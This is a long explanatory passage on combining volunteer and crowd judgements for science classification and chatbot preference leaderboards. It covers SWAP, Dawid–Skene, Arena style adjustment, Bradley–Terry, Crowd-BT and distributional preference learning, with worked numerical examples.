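The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP) also uses confusion matrices, but it estimates them from gold items. In the first Space Warps project, about 37,000 volunteers classified some 430,000 images. The gold items were images with simulated lenses and images that experts had found to contain no lenses. They made up about two in five of the images a volunteer saw at first, falling to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. The site told volunteers immediately whether they had classified a gold item correctly, so the gold items trained volunteers as well as testing them.

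For every other image, SWAP keeps a running probability that it contains a lens. The starting value, or prior, is how common lenses are. Each vote multiplies the odds by an amount that depends on the voter's confusion matrix, following Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this vote if there is a lens / chance of this vote if there is not)

Suppose one image in 1,000 contains the object, and volunteers say yes to 90% of the images that contain it and 10% of those that don't. Each yes multiplies the odds by 9:

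| Yes votes in a row | Probability that the object is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 98% |

If volunteers are wrong 10% of the time, a no divides the odds that an object is present by 9, which cancels one yes. Three such volunteers can agree that they see a rare object and still be more likely wrong than right, because empty images are so common that even this error rate produces many false alarms. A plurality vote does not account for how rare the object is.

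In the original project, SWAP flagged an image once its probability passed 95% and removed it from the site once it fell below one in ten million. Most images needed only about ten votes to reach one of these limits, so volunteers did not waste effort on clearly empty images.

When Marshall and colleagues tested the system on its own gold items, it found about 90% of the simulated lenses and flagged very few empty images. They also ran a version that fixed everyone's accuracy at 75%, so that all votes counted equally. That version always found fewer than 80% of the simulated lenses in the first stage of the project, and fewer than 60% in the harder second stage. These are large gains, but the researchers had picked simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see and expected the system to find a smaller share of real ones.

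The gain may not come entirely from telling good volunteers from bad ones, because the equal-weight version also assumed that people miss real lenses as often as they report false ones. A confusion matrix allows those two error rates to differ. Holloway and colleagues provide a better test of how much individual weights matter. In their project, 769 volunteers graded about 9,000 candidates from the Euclid space telescope as definite, probable, possible or not lenses. The researchers analysed the answers once with a separate matrix for each volunteer and once with a single matrix for the whole crowd.

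Individual matrices confirmed definite lenses much faster than the crowd-wide matrix, but the two methods were about equally slow on the intermediate grades. On images without a lens, the crowd-wide matrix reached 85% confidence after only four votes. It required 2,000 graded answers from the whole crowd, while each individual four-by-four matrix had to be estimated from one volunteer's graded answers, typically just 13. A project with many brief visitors can therefore correct for the crowd's usual mistakes even if it can't measure any individual's skill.

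The gold items were a weak point here because no one had confirmed which candidates were real. The "right" grade was the average of the grades given by professional researchers. They often disagreed about the intermediate cases, and some were much more optimistic than others.

### Why a score of 99% may not mean 99%

SWAP is still in use. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which volunteers made more than 4.5 million classifications of about 300,000 objects. The software adds imaginary answers to each person's record, as described above, so a newcomer has an estimated accuracy of 50% and no influence until they have answered some gold items.

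The researchers use the results as scores for ranking images and warn that they are not true probabilities. For example, images went straight to experts if their score, read as a probability, implied less than about a one-in-750-million chance that there was no lens. But in earlier searches, experts had rated only 50–85% of the images above that cut-off as definite or probable lenses.

Holloway and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training images, which contained simulated lenses instead of real ones. Shared errors probably contribute too, because SWAP multiplies the odds as if each vote were independent evidence. If a ring-shaped galaxy looks like a lens to nearly everybody, 20 mistaken votes produce near certainty that it is one.

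A volunteer's skill also varies with the item. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) applied SWAP to a supernova search and got considerably better results than the volunteers' raw votes did. But the basic version of SWAP gives a volunteer the same weight for bright and faint objects. The paper suggests measuring skill separately at each brightness level, although this divides each volunteer's gold items into even smaller groups.

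Weighting volunteers individually also introduces some errors. In a sample of the simulated lenses that SWAP missed, Marshall and colleagues traced about 60% of the misses to runs of votes from inexperienced volunteers. Each of those votes changed the estimated probability of a lens only slightly, so the estimate drifted more or less at random. More rarely, a single mistake by a highly rated volunteer was enough to push an empty image above the detection threshold.

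### When weighting adds little

Li and colleagues compared majority voting with nine established alternatives on 19 sets of crowd-sourced labels, for tasks such as judging the mood of a tweet or identifying a dog's breed. Majority voting was right 82.0% of the time on average and Dawid–Skene 83.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best method reached 83.5%. One of the top methods was the researchers' own, which gives each person a single weight and assumes they are about average until there is evidence otherwise.

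These gains are much smaller than those in Space Warps. Most of the 19 datasets had at least five labels per item from reasonably careful people, so the majority was usually right already. Space Warps volunteers were looking for something very rare, and thousands of them were beginners.

The number of labels per person matters a great deal. Models that estimate a full confusion matrix for each person did well on a few datasets where people behaved very differently depending on the true answer, such as one in which they looked for ducks in photographs. These models did badly where there was too little data to estimate everyone's matrix, or where some answers were too rare to measure anyone's accuracy on them. In those cases, differences in estimated skill can be due to chance.

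Li and colleagues report that weighting helps most when each item has three or fewer labels, because one good volunteer can then settle a disagreement. But organisers have to know who the good volunteers are. With only one label per item, there is no other label to weigh it against, and Dawid–Skene cannot compare volunteers because no two of them have answered the same question.

Volunteers' skill is hard to estimate in Arena because each person casts few votes and each prompt usually gets only one. Gold items, which have known answers, would also be difficult to slip in because visitors write their own prompts. Estimating skill would have been more realistic in OpenAssistant, at least for the most active volunteers, because they ranked some of the same replies.

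None of these methods removes an error that everyone shares, unless the gold items happen to include it. If volunteers trust confident, well-formatted answers, Dawid–Skene will give the most weight to those who trust them most consistently. If the gold items included polished but false replies, SWAP would give less weight to people who fall for them. But where people want different things, models like these treat a minority taste as a lack of skill. If someone likes short answers and most of the crowd likes long ones, that person's votes would gradually count for less.

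## How well do volunteers' preferences match expert judgement?

Most comparisons between two chatbot answers have no answer key, so researchers usually test volunteers' votes against expert opinion. Experts also make mistakes and have personal tastes, so such a test needs to measure how often experts agree with one another.

### Arena's test against experts

Chiang and colleagues compared volunteers' votes with expert judgement for their 2024 paper. They took 160 random votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and another 160 comparing GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

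| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

In the Llama pairing, the experts agreed with each other 12 to 17 percentage points more often than they agreed with the voters. Chiang and colleagues think most of this gap came from voters making mistakes or overlooking false claims. The result for the GPT-3.5 pairing is less clear, because the voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. With 160 votes, each of these figures has a margin of error of five to seven points.

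A bigger difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo was much better than both opponents. The experts preferred it in 82–89% of cases, so a voter who always chose it without reading anything would have agreed with them about that often. In all four comparisons, that is more often than the real voters agreed with them. If we ignore ties, kappa between voters and experts was somewhere between −0.1 and 0.4. Kappa between the experts themselves was about 0.5 in the Llama pairing but only 0.2 in the other. We can therefore learn little from the 72–83% agreement about how well voters judge any single pair of answers.

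The overall win rates are more reassuring. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo over Llama 81% of the time and over GPT-3.5 76% of the time, while the experts averaged 88% and 86%. The voters picked the same winner as the experts but by a smaller margin, which is the effect random errors would have. However, people mostly consult a leaderboard to choose between closely matched models, and this test included no such pair.

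### Careful people also disagree

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) studied how careful annotators judge answers. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", judging thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately.

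The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across four pairs of models and five qualities, and averaged about 0.06. Fifteen of the 20 values were below 0.1. The study was small, but its conditions were much better than those on a public voting site.

Agreement is higher among specialists, though it depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and kappa was about 0.50 for law but 0.35 for the arts. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Researchers with closely matched backgrounds agreed 82% of the time.

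Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence that an annotator is bad. A project that removed everyone who often disagreed with others would lose some careful people, especially on open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest comparing the model rankings implied by each person's votes, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This method needs many votes per person, but Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three.

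### Why people disagree

Two people may choose different answers because one of them was careless or lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake, because the answers were about equally good, or because they want different things from an answer. Organisers should respond differently in each case, because more votes will average out carelessness but won't supply missing knowledge, and a difference in values isn't an error.

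A single vote looks the same whatever the cause, but further evidence can help to separate them:

| Cause | Same person judges the pair again later | Same person sees a reliable fact-check | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | May change, because they read more closely | Vague, or doesn't fit the answers |
| Missing knowledge | Usually stays the same | Often changes | Praises a false claim |
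| Near-equal answers | Often changes | Rarely matters | Mentions a small detail |
| Different values | Usually stays the same | Usually stays the same | Names a quality that others care less about |

In SciArena, researchers who judged the same answers again after at least two weeks repeated their earlier choice 94% of the time. Two people with identical views and the same amount of inconsistency would also agree 94% of the time. Different researchers actually agreed 82% of the time, so about two-thirds of their disagreement came from lasting differences in knowledge or taste. The true share may be smaller if some researchers remembered their first choice.

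Separating gaps in knowledge from differences in taste requires a different test, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses a design that could help. Computer science experts judged answers to randomly assigned questions, then to questions closer to their own expertise, and finally to questions they had written themselves. If agreement rises as the questions get closer to what people know, a lack of knowledge probably caused some of the disagreement.

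Written reasons are cheaper to collect, and Zhao, Rush and Goyal add that having to give one may discourage people from voting without thinking. But a reason can be hard to classify. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about COVID vaccine safety and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The user was wrong, but a fact-check would probably not have changed their vote.

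Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to estimate differences in taste from votes alone. They had a language model score every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then fitted a statistical model to 115,396 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Some of those users may not care about accuracy, but others may have been unable to see the errors, and the language model may have scored some answers wrongly. Another version of the statistical model fits the votes equally well, and in that version 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

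### Biases that voters share

The clearest shared bias is a preference for longer answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. But some of the weaker models often gave very short answers, so the longer answer was sometimes better.

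Fradkin and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing answers with the same accuracy score and allowing for differences between models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's version of Arena, with similar adjustments but no accuracy score. The table shows the chance that an answer beats an otherwise similar one. A "typical amount" is one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary.

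| Difference between the answers | Chance of winning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Longer by a typical amount | 60% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| Longer by a typical amount | 52% | Zilinskas and colleagues |
| More bold text by a typical amount | 53% | Zilinskas and colleagues |
| Contains a table | 54% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| Contains tentative wording | 47.5% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% | Fradkin and colleagues |
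| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% | Fradkin and colleagues |

Large differences in accuracy matter more to voters than style does, but a typical difference in length matters slightly more than a smaller difference in accuracy, such as that between a perfect answer and one that scores 7. The two estimates for length differ partly because Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length.

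Some style preferences are better described as individual tastes than as shared biases. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, but 42% prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji. The effect of bold text also varied with conversation length. Without adjustments for length and language, a typical difference in bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one question, but by 7% in longer conversations. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that closer reading weakens the effect.

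The evidence on tone is mixed. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. In Fradkin and colleagues' statistical model, a positive tone raised the chance of winning only to about 51%, so very positive answers may win mainly because of their other features or the chatbots that write them. Tentative wording lowered the chance of winning by slightly more than a positive tone raised it, which suggests a small advantage for sounding confident.

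Agreement with the user is harder to measure, because voting records rarely show what the user believed beforehand. Controlled experiments are better suited to this. In one, described in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers altered a single feature of an answer, such as its length, jargon or flattery of the user. Three paid annotators then compared each altered answer with the original and explained their choices. Arena's figures on positive tone can't replace such an experiment, since a friendly answer can still contradict the user.

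### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena's ranking includes a correction for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site at the time, explains the method. It adds a style term, s, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

Here a and b are the two models' scores, and s is the advantage that A's answer gets from its style. The method calculates s from the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It measures each difference relative to the combined total:

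difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore have a difference of only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a difference of 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The method then puts the differences on a common scale and multiplies each by a coefficient, which it estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, so a wordy model no longer gets full credit for wins that the length of its answers helps to explain.

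In 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. A typical advantage in length raises a model's chance of beating an equal model from 50% to 56%, but it raises an 88% chance only to 90%. Style therefore matters most when models are closely matched, and a test on unevenly matched pairs, like the one with the Berkeley students, could easily miss its effect. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, similarly notes that style may decide the vote when both models describe an image reasonably well.

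The adjustment changed the middle of the 2024 ranking much more than the top. The first-placed model kept its position, while Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Huang and colleagues report that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

The basic adjustment does not correct for tone, emoji or vocabulary. Arena later built a version that also corrects for tone and emoji, and in it Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Neither version corrects for agreement with the user or for false claims that voters missed.

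The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths problem both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate the two effects. If style were only a source of bias, adjusting for it should make the ranking agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven than the unadjusted one did, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

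Adjusting for style can change a model's rank a great deal. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th before the site's style adjustment and 1st after it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. This seems sensible while nobody can show which is more accurate.

### Errors that lay voters miss

Adjusting for style doesn't help when voters believe a false answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. False claims are harder to spot than bad grammar because even a fluent reader has to know the subject or check the claim.

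*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports a fact-check of 50 real conversations. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. As models improve, their remaining errors will probably become harder for lay voters to notice, although *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that voters have also become harder to please.

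Citations offer a good comparison between lay and specialist voters. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed votes from ordinary Arena visitors on models that search the web, and SciArena did much the same with researchers. Both used style coefficients like Arena's, where a positive number means that a feature goes with winning:

| Feature | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (researchers) |
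|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support the text | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More citations that don't support the text | 0.273 | −0.154 |

The general public favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, whereas researchers penalised them. Part of the difference may come from the sites, since SciArena removes most formatting, covers only scientific questions, and groups irrelevant citations with ones that contradict the text. But these differences alone seem unlikely to explain the shift from a clear preference to a clear dislike.

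When three experts rejudged 100 votes from Search Arena, they agreed with the users on 68% of them, excluding ties. Experts don't always know better than the user, since, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the user knows what they wanted. Experts also can't judge subjects they don't know. Three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from its wider community and could not judge 17 for this reason. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

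The gap between lay people and experts can be much wider. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) discusses a well-known set of ratings of written summaries, in which the correlation between crowd workers' and experts' scores was close to zero. The crowd workers agreed with one another reasonably well, at 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement among the experts was 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. A project that checked only whether its contributors agreed could have preferred the crowd's ratings to the experts' first-round ratings.

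One reason for the mismatch was a halo effect, in which crowd workers gave a summary similar marks for every quality even when it was good in some ways and bad in others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings on individual qualities. For consistency, which usually means whether a summary is faithful to the original text, agreement (alpha) between the crowd and the experts was −0.35, worse than chance. Gemma 3, a language model doing the same job, scored 0.65. The crowd workers were paid to rate other people's texts, so Arena voters may do better on their own questions. But each Arena vote is one overall verdict, so we can't tell from it whether a halo effect influenced the voter.

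Asking people whether they are experts may not identify the more accurate annotators. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%. A group of local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%. The study suggests that the recruitment website's question about expertise was unclear, so people with no training in linguistics said yes. SciArena screened its first group of 102 researchers more strictly. They all had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour's training before they voted.

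## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Even researchers with an hour's training disagreed about which answer was better, so every project needs a rule for turning conflicting votes into scores or a ranking. The choice matters most when people want different things, because two reasonable rules can then pick different winners from the same votes.

### Turning votes into scores

The Bradley–Terry model starts from the idea that every option has a strength, and that the odds of one option beating another are the ratio of their strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, it should win three comparisons for every one that B wins, or 75% of them. Writing each strength as e^s, where s is the option's score, gives the formula from the first section:

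P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so analysts fix one point on the scale, for example by setting one option's score to 0.

Suppose ten people compare each pair of three answers. A beats both B and C 7–3, and B beats C 7–3, so A has 14 wins, B has 10 and C has 6. A computer can start every answer's score at 0, which predicts ten wins each. A won more than ten, so its score goes up, and C won fewer, so its score goes down. The votes are most probable when each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which happens here with scores of about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C.

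| Comparison | Actual result | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 64% |
| B beats C | 70% | 64% |
| A beats C | 70% | 76% |

The predictions are a compromise because the results don't fit a single scale. On such a scale, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time, but the observed rate was different.

If C loses every comparison, the calculation can't find a finite best score for it, because lowering the score always makes the votes slightly more probable. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) solve this by adding an imaginary option that wins once and loses once against every real option.

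### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores fits everybody, that all voters are equally reliable, and that votes are independent, but none of these assumptions is quite true of volunteers.

A single scale can't represent a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all by 7–3, each answer would have ten wins. The model would give them equal scores and predict that each answer has a 50% chance of winning any pairing.

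When the scale fits badly, the scores also depend on which pairs people compared most often. In the earlier example, if most of the votes had been on A against C, the scoring model would have matched that 70% more closely and moved A and C closer together. Arena shows closely matched models more often, so Chiang and colleagues weight the votes to give every pair equal influence. They also calculate margins of error with a method that stays valid when the scoring model is wrong. These margins are valid for the best-fitting scores, but those scores can still be a poor summary of what voters think.

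Independence is the hardest assumption to relax, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that it often fails in practice. Arena adjusts for style, which is one influence that voters share. Chen and colleagues limited each annotator to 40 comparisons so that a few prolific people could not dominate.

### Allowing for unreliable voters

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) observes that ranking methods typically ignore differences in voters' reliability. Chen and colleagues' alternative, Crowd-BT, gives each voter k a reliability, η_k (eta), which is the chance that the voter agrees with the true preference. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, then

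P(voter k picks i) = η_k × P + (1 − η_k) × (1 − P)

Suppose P is 80%. A voter with a reliability of 1 picks i 80% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.9 picks it 74% of the time. A voter with a reliability of 0.5 picks i 50% of the time whatever P is, so their votes have no effect on the scores. At a reliability of 0.1, the figure is 26%, and the model counts a vote against i as evidence for i.

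*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this kind of model as a combination of Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry. Like Dawid–Skene, the model alternates between two estimates, in this case the scores and each person's reliability. It starts by assuming that everyone is perfectly reliable.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated annotators who cast 4,000 votes on 100 items. The table shows how many pairs of items each method put in the right order:

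| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with five gold pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the mathematics. If we reverse every score and replace every reliability η with 1 − η, the model predicts the same votes, so the votes alone can't show which side is right. Crowd-BT therefore starts by assuming that most people are right. If that is false, it does worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry. Five gold pairs per person were enough to keep the ranking from coming out reversed.

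Crowd-BT's advantage over Bradley–Terry was much smaller with real people than in the simulations. Chen and colleagues asked 624 paid annotators which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order and Bradley–Terry 68.2%. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) cites this work for the view that Bradley–Terry "performs badly" when workers vary in reliability. It did perform badly in the simulations, but the annotators in the real test were mostly good, and treating them equally lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

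Other models give each person a precision instead. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes several in its comparison of methods. The precision multiplies the difference between the scores, so someone with low precision votes almost at random on close pairs but still gets the obvious ones right. This suits a person whose judgement is slightly imprecise. Crowd-BT better describes someone who clicks without reading, because that person gets obvious pairs wrong too.

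### Finding attentive users without gold items

When people vote on answers to their own prompts, organisers can't easily test them with gold items or repeated questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by taking the two answers from models of unequal ability and recording how often each user picks the stronger model's answer:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

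Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, and μ (mu) is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model. If μ is 80%, a half-attentive user picks the stronger model 65% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The method doesn't need the prompts or the answers.

Suppose a user picks the stronger model in 34 of 50 votes, or 68%. That implies an attentiveness of 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. But with only 50 votes, the user's true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 79%, which corresponds to an attentiveness of roughly 0.1 to 1. Cai and Li therefore estimate how attentiveness varies across all users and combine that estimate with each user's own record.

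Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with about 50 votes each. They used a reward model to generate the choices an attentive user would make, then replaced some of them with random choices. They then dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining votes. Across eight set-ups, this raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 8 percentage points.

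The benefit of filtering depended on the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the answers. When attentive users would have preferred the stronger model's answer 98% of the time, filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59%, although filtering with perfect knowledge of users' attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. To use this method, a company has to show its users some answers it expects to be worse.

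These results are encouraging about random clicking but provide little evidence about real disagreement. Every attentive user in the main simulations had the same preferences, taken from the reward model that also evaluated the trained models at the end.

Real users with unusual tastes would be a problem. Someone who reads carefully and prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same votes as someone who would always prefer it but pays attention only a fifth of the time. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into groups, such as mathematicians and biologists, and estimating μ separately for each one. This worked in a simulation with two groups, but the method was given each user's group as an input.

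### Merging rankings without scores

OpenAssistant had several people rank each set of replies, so it could merge their rankings without putting the replies on a scale. Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. The standard method has four steps:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many people prefer each one.
2. List the winning results from the largest majority to the smallest.
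3. Accept each result in turn, but skip any that would create a cycle with those already accepted.
4. Read the final order from the accepted results.

Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies. Four of them choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Each person's ranking makes sense, but together they form a cycle:

| Result | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | 7–2 | Accept |
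| A beats B | 6–3 | Accept |
| C beats A | 5–4 | Skip, because A is already above B and B above C |

The final order is A, B, C. This goes against the five people who preferred C to A, but theirs was the narrowest majority. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes would give A and B equal scores, since each wins ten comparisons, and rank C last because it wins only seven.

Ranked pairs suits a project with only a few rankings of each set of replies, but it treats all volunteers equally. The merged list also doesn't record how close any result was, so a reward model trained on it gives a 5–4 result the same weight as a unanimous one.

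### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of volunteers always choose detailed answers and 40% always choose brief ones. The Bradley–Terry model scores detailed answers 0.41 higher than brief ones. It would give the same difference if every volunteer slightly preferred detail and chose it 60% of the time. A chatbot trained to raise this score then gives everyone detailed answers, including the 40% who always choose brief ones.

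Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem as one of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who is voting. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks options by their Borda count, which here is an option's average chance of beating the others. In elections, the Borda count gives candidates points based on where each voter ranks them. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give any option any score.

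A Borda winner can lose a direct vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. A would come first without C, an answer that everybody thinks is worse than B. Ranked pairs puts A first with or without C.

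B may be the better compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has chosen this voting rule, probably without meaning to.

The rule can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

Votes also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and don't want to read about Pell Grants (US government grants for low-income students). Suppose including the information is worth −1 to 80% of users, who find it a nuisance, and +20 to the 20% it helps. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 on average, but 80% of them would vote against it.

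Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such votes, even with an unlimited number of them. They also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, since some people have extreme ones. However, they show that if random error affects all options equally, then under mild conditions the pooled scores still rank the options by average benefit.

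### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A mixture model assumes that the crowd contains several types of voter, each with its own set of scores. It estimates the scores, the size of each type and the type that each person probably belongs to. For two types that make up shares w and 1 − w of the crowd, the chance that a random voter picks i over j is

P = w × P₁ + (1 − w) × P₂

Detecting groups with different preferences requires several votes per person. If everyone slightly preferred detail and chose it 60% of the time, two votes by the same person on similar pairs would agree 52% of the time. If 60% of people always chose detail and 40% never did, the two votes would always agree. With one vote per person, both crowds produce the same 60–40 result, and no statistical method can tell them apart. Arena's early data have so few votes per person that they provide very little information for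 fitting a mixture model.

Conflicting preferences are easier to combine when people's backgrounds are known. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model for ordinary labels that uses annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement between groups from spam, meaning labels given without a real attempt at the task. In simulations, the model recovered most of the true labels for a minority group that had supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by a further 4.22% on average as the spam rate rose from zero to 25%. Some items had too few minority annotators for the model to distinguish a real difference of opinion from spam.

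A reward model can also keep some of the disagreement when nobody has recorded who voted. Distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Answers that divide people get a wide range. Unlike uncertainty from having too few votes, this spread doesn't disappear as more votes come in.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic preference data from the first section. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They mixed the two halves without labeling which half each comparison came from. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture (measured by r²), so the method had detected the conflict.

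A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. One version of the new method reduced this to 13% by using a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so that an answer had to be acceptable by both standards. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Without that cautious scoring, the same version scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, more often than the standard model.

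A wide range shows that people's choices conflict, but it doesn't show why. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count careless and inconsistent judgements as hidden context, so random clicking could widen the range as much as a real difference in values.

### Careless voters and honest minorities

Crowd-BT performs worst when a minority honestly disagrees with the majority. In the crowd that splits 60–40 between detailed and brief answers, it would give the majority a reliability near 1 and the minority a reliability near 0. It would then count the minority's votes for brief answers as votes for detailed ones, so the divided crowd would look unanimous. A person who agreed with the majority on half of the comparisons would get a reliability of about 0.5, the same as someone who chose answers by tossing a coin.

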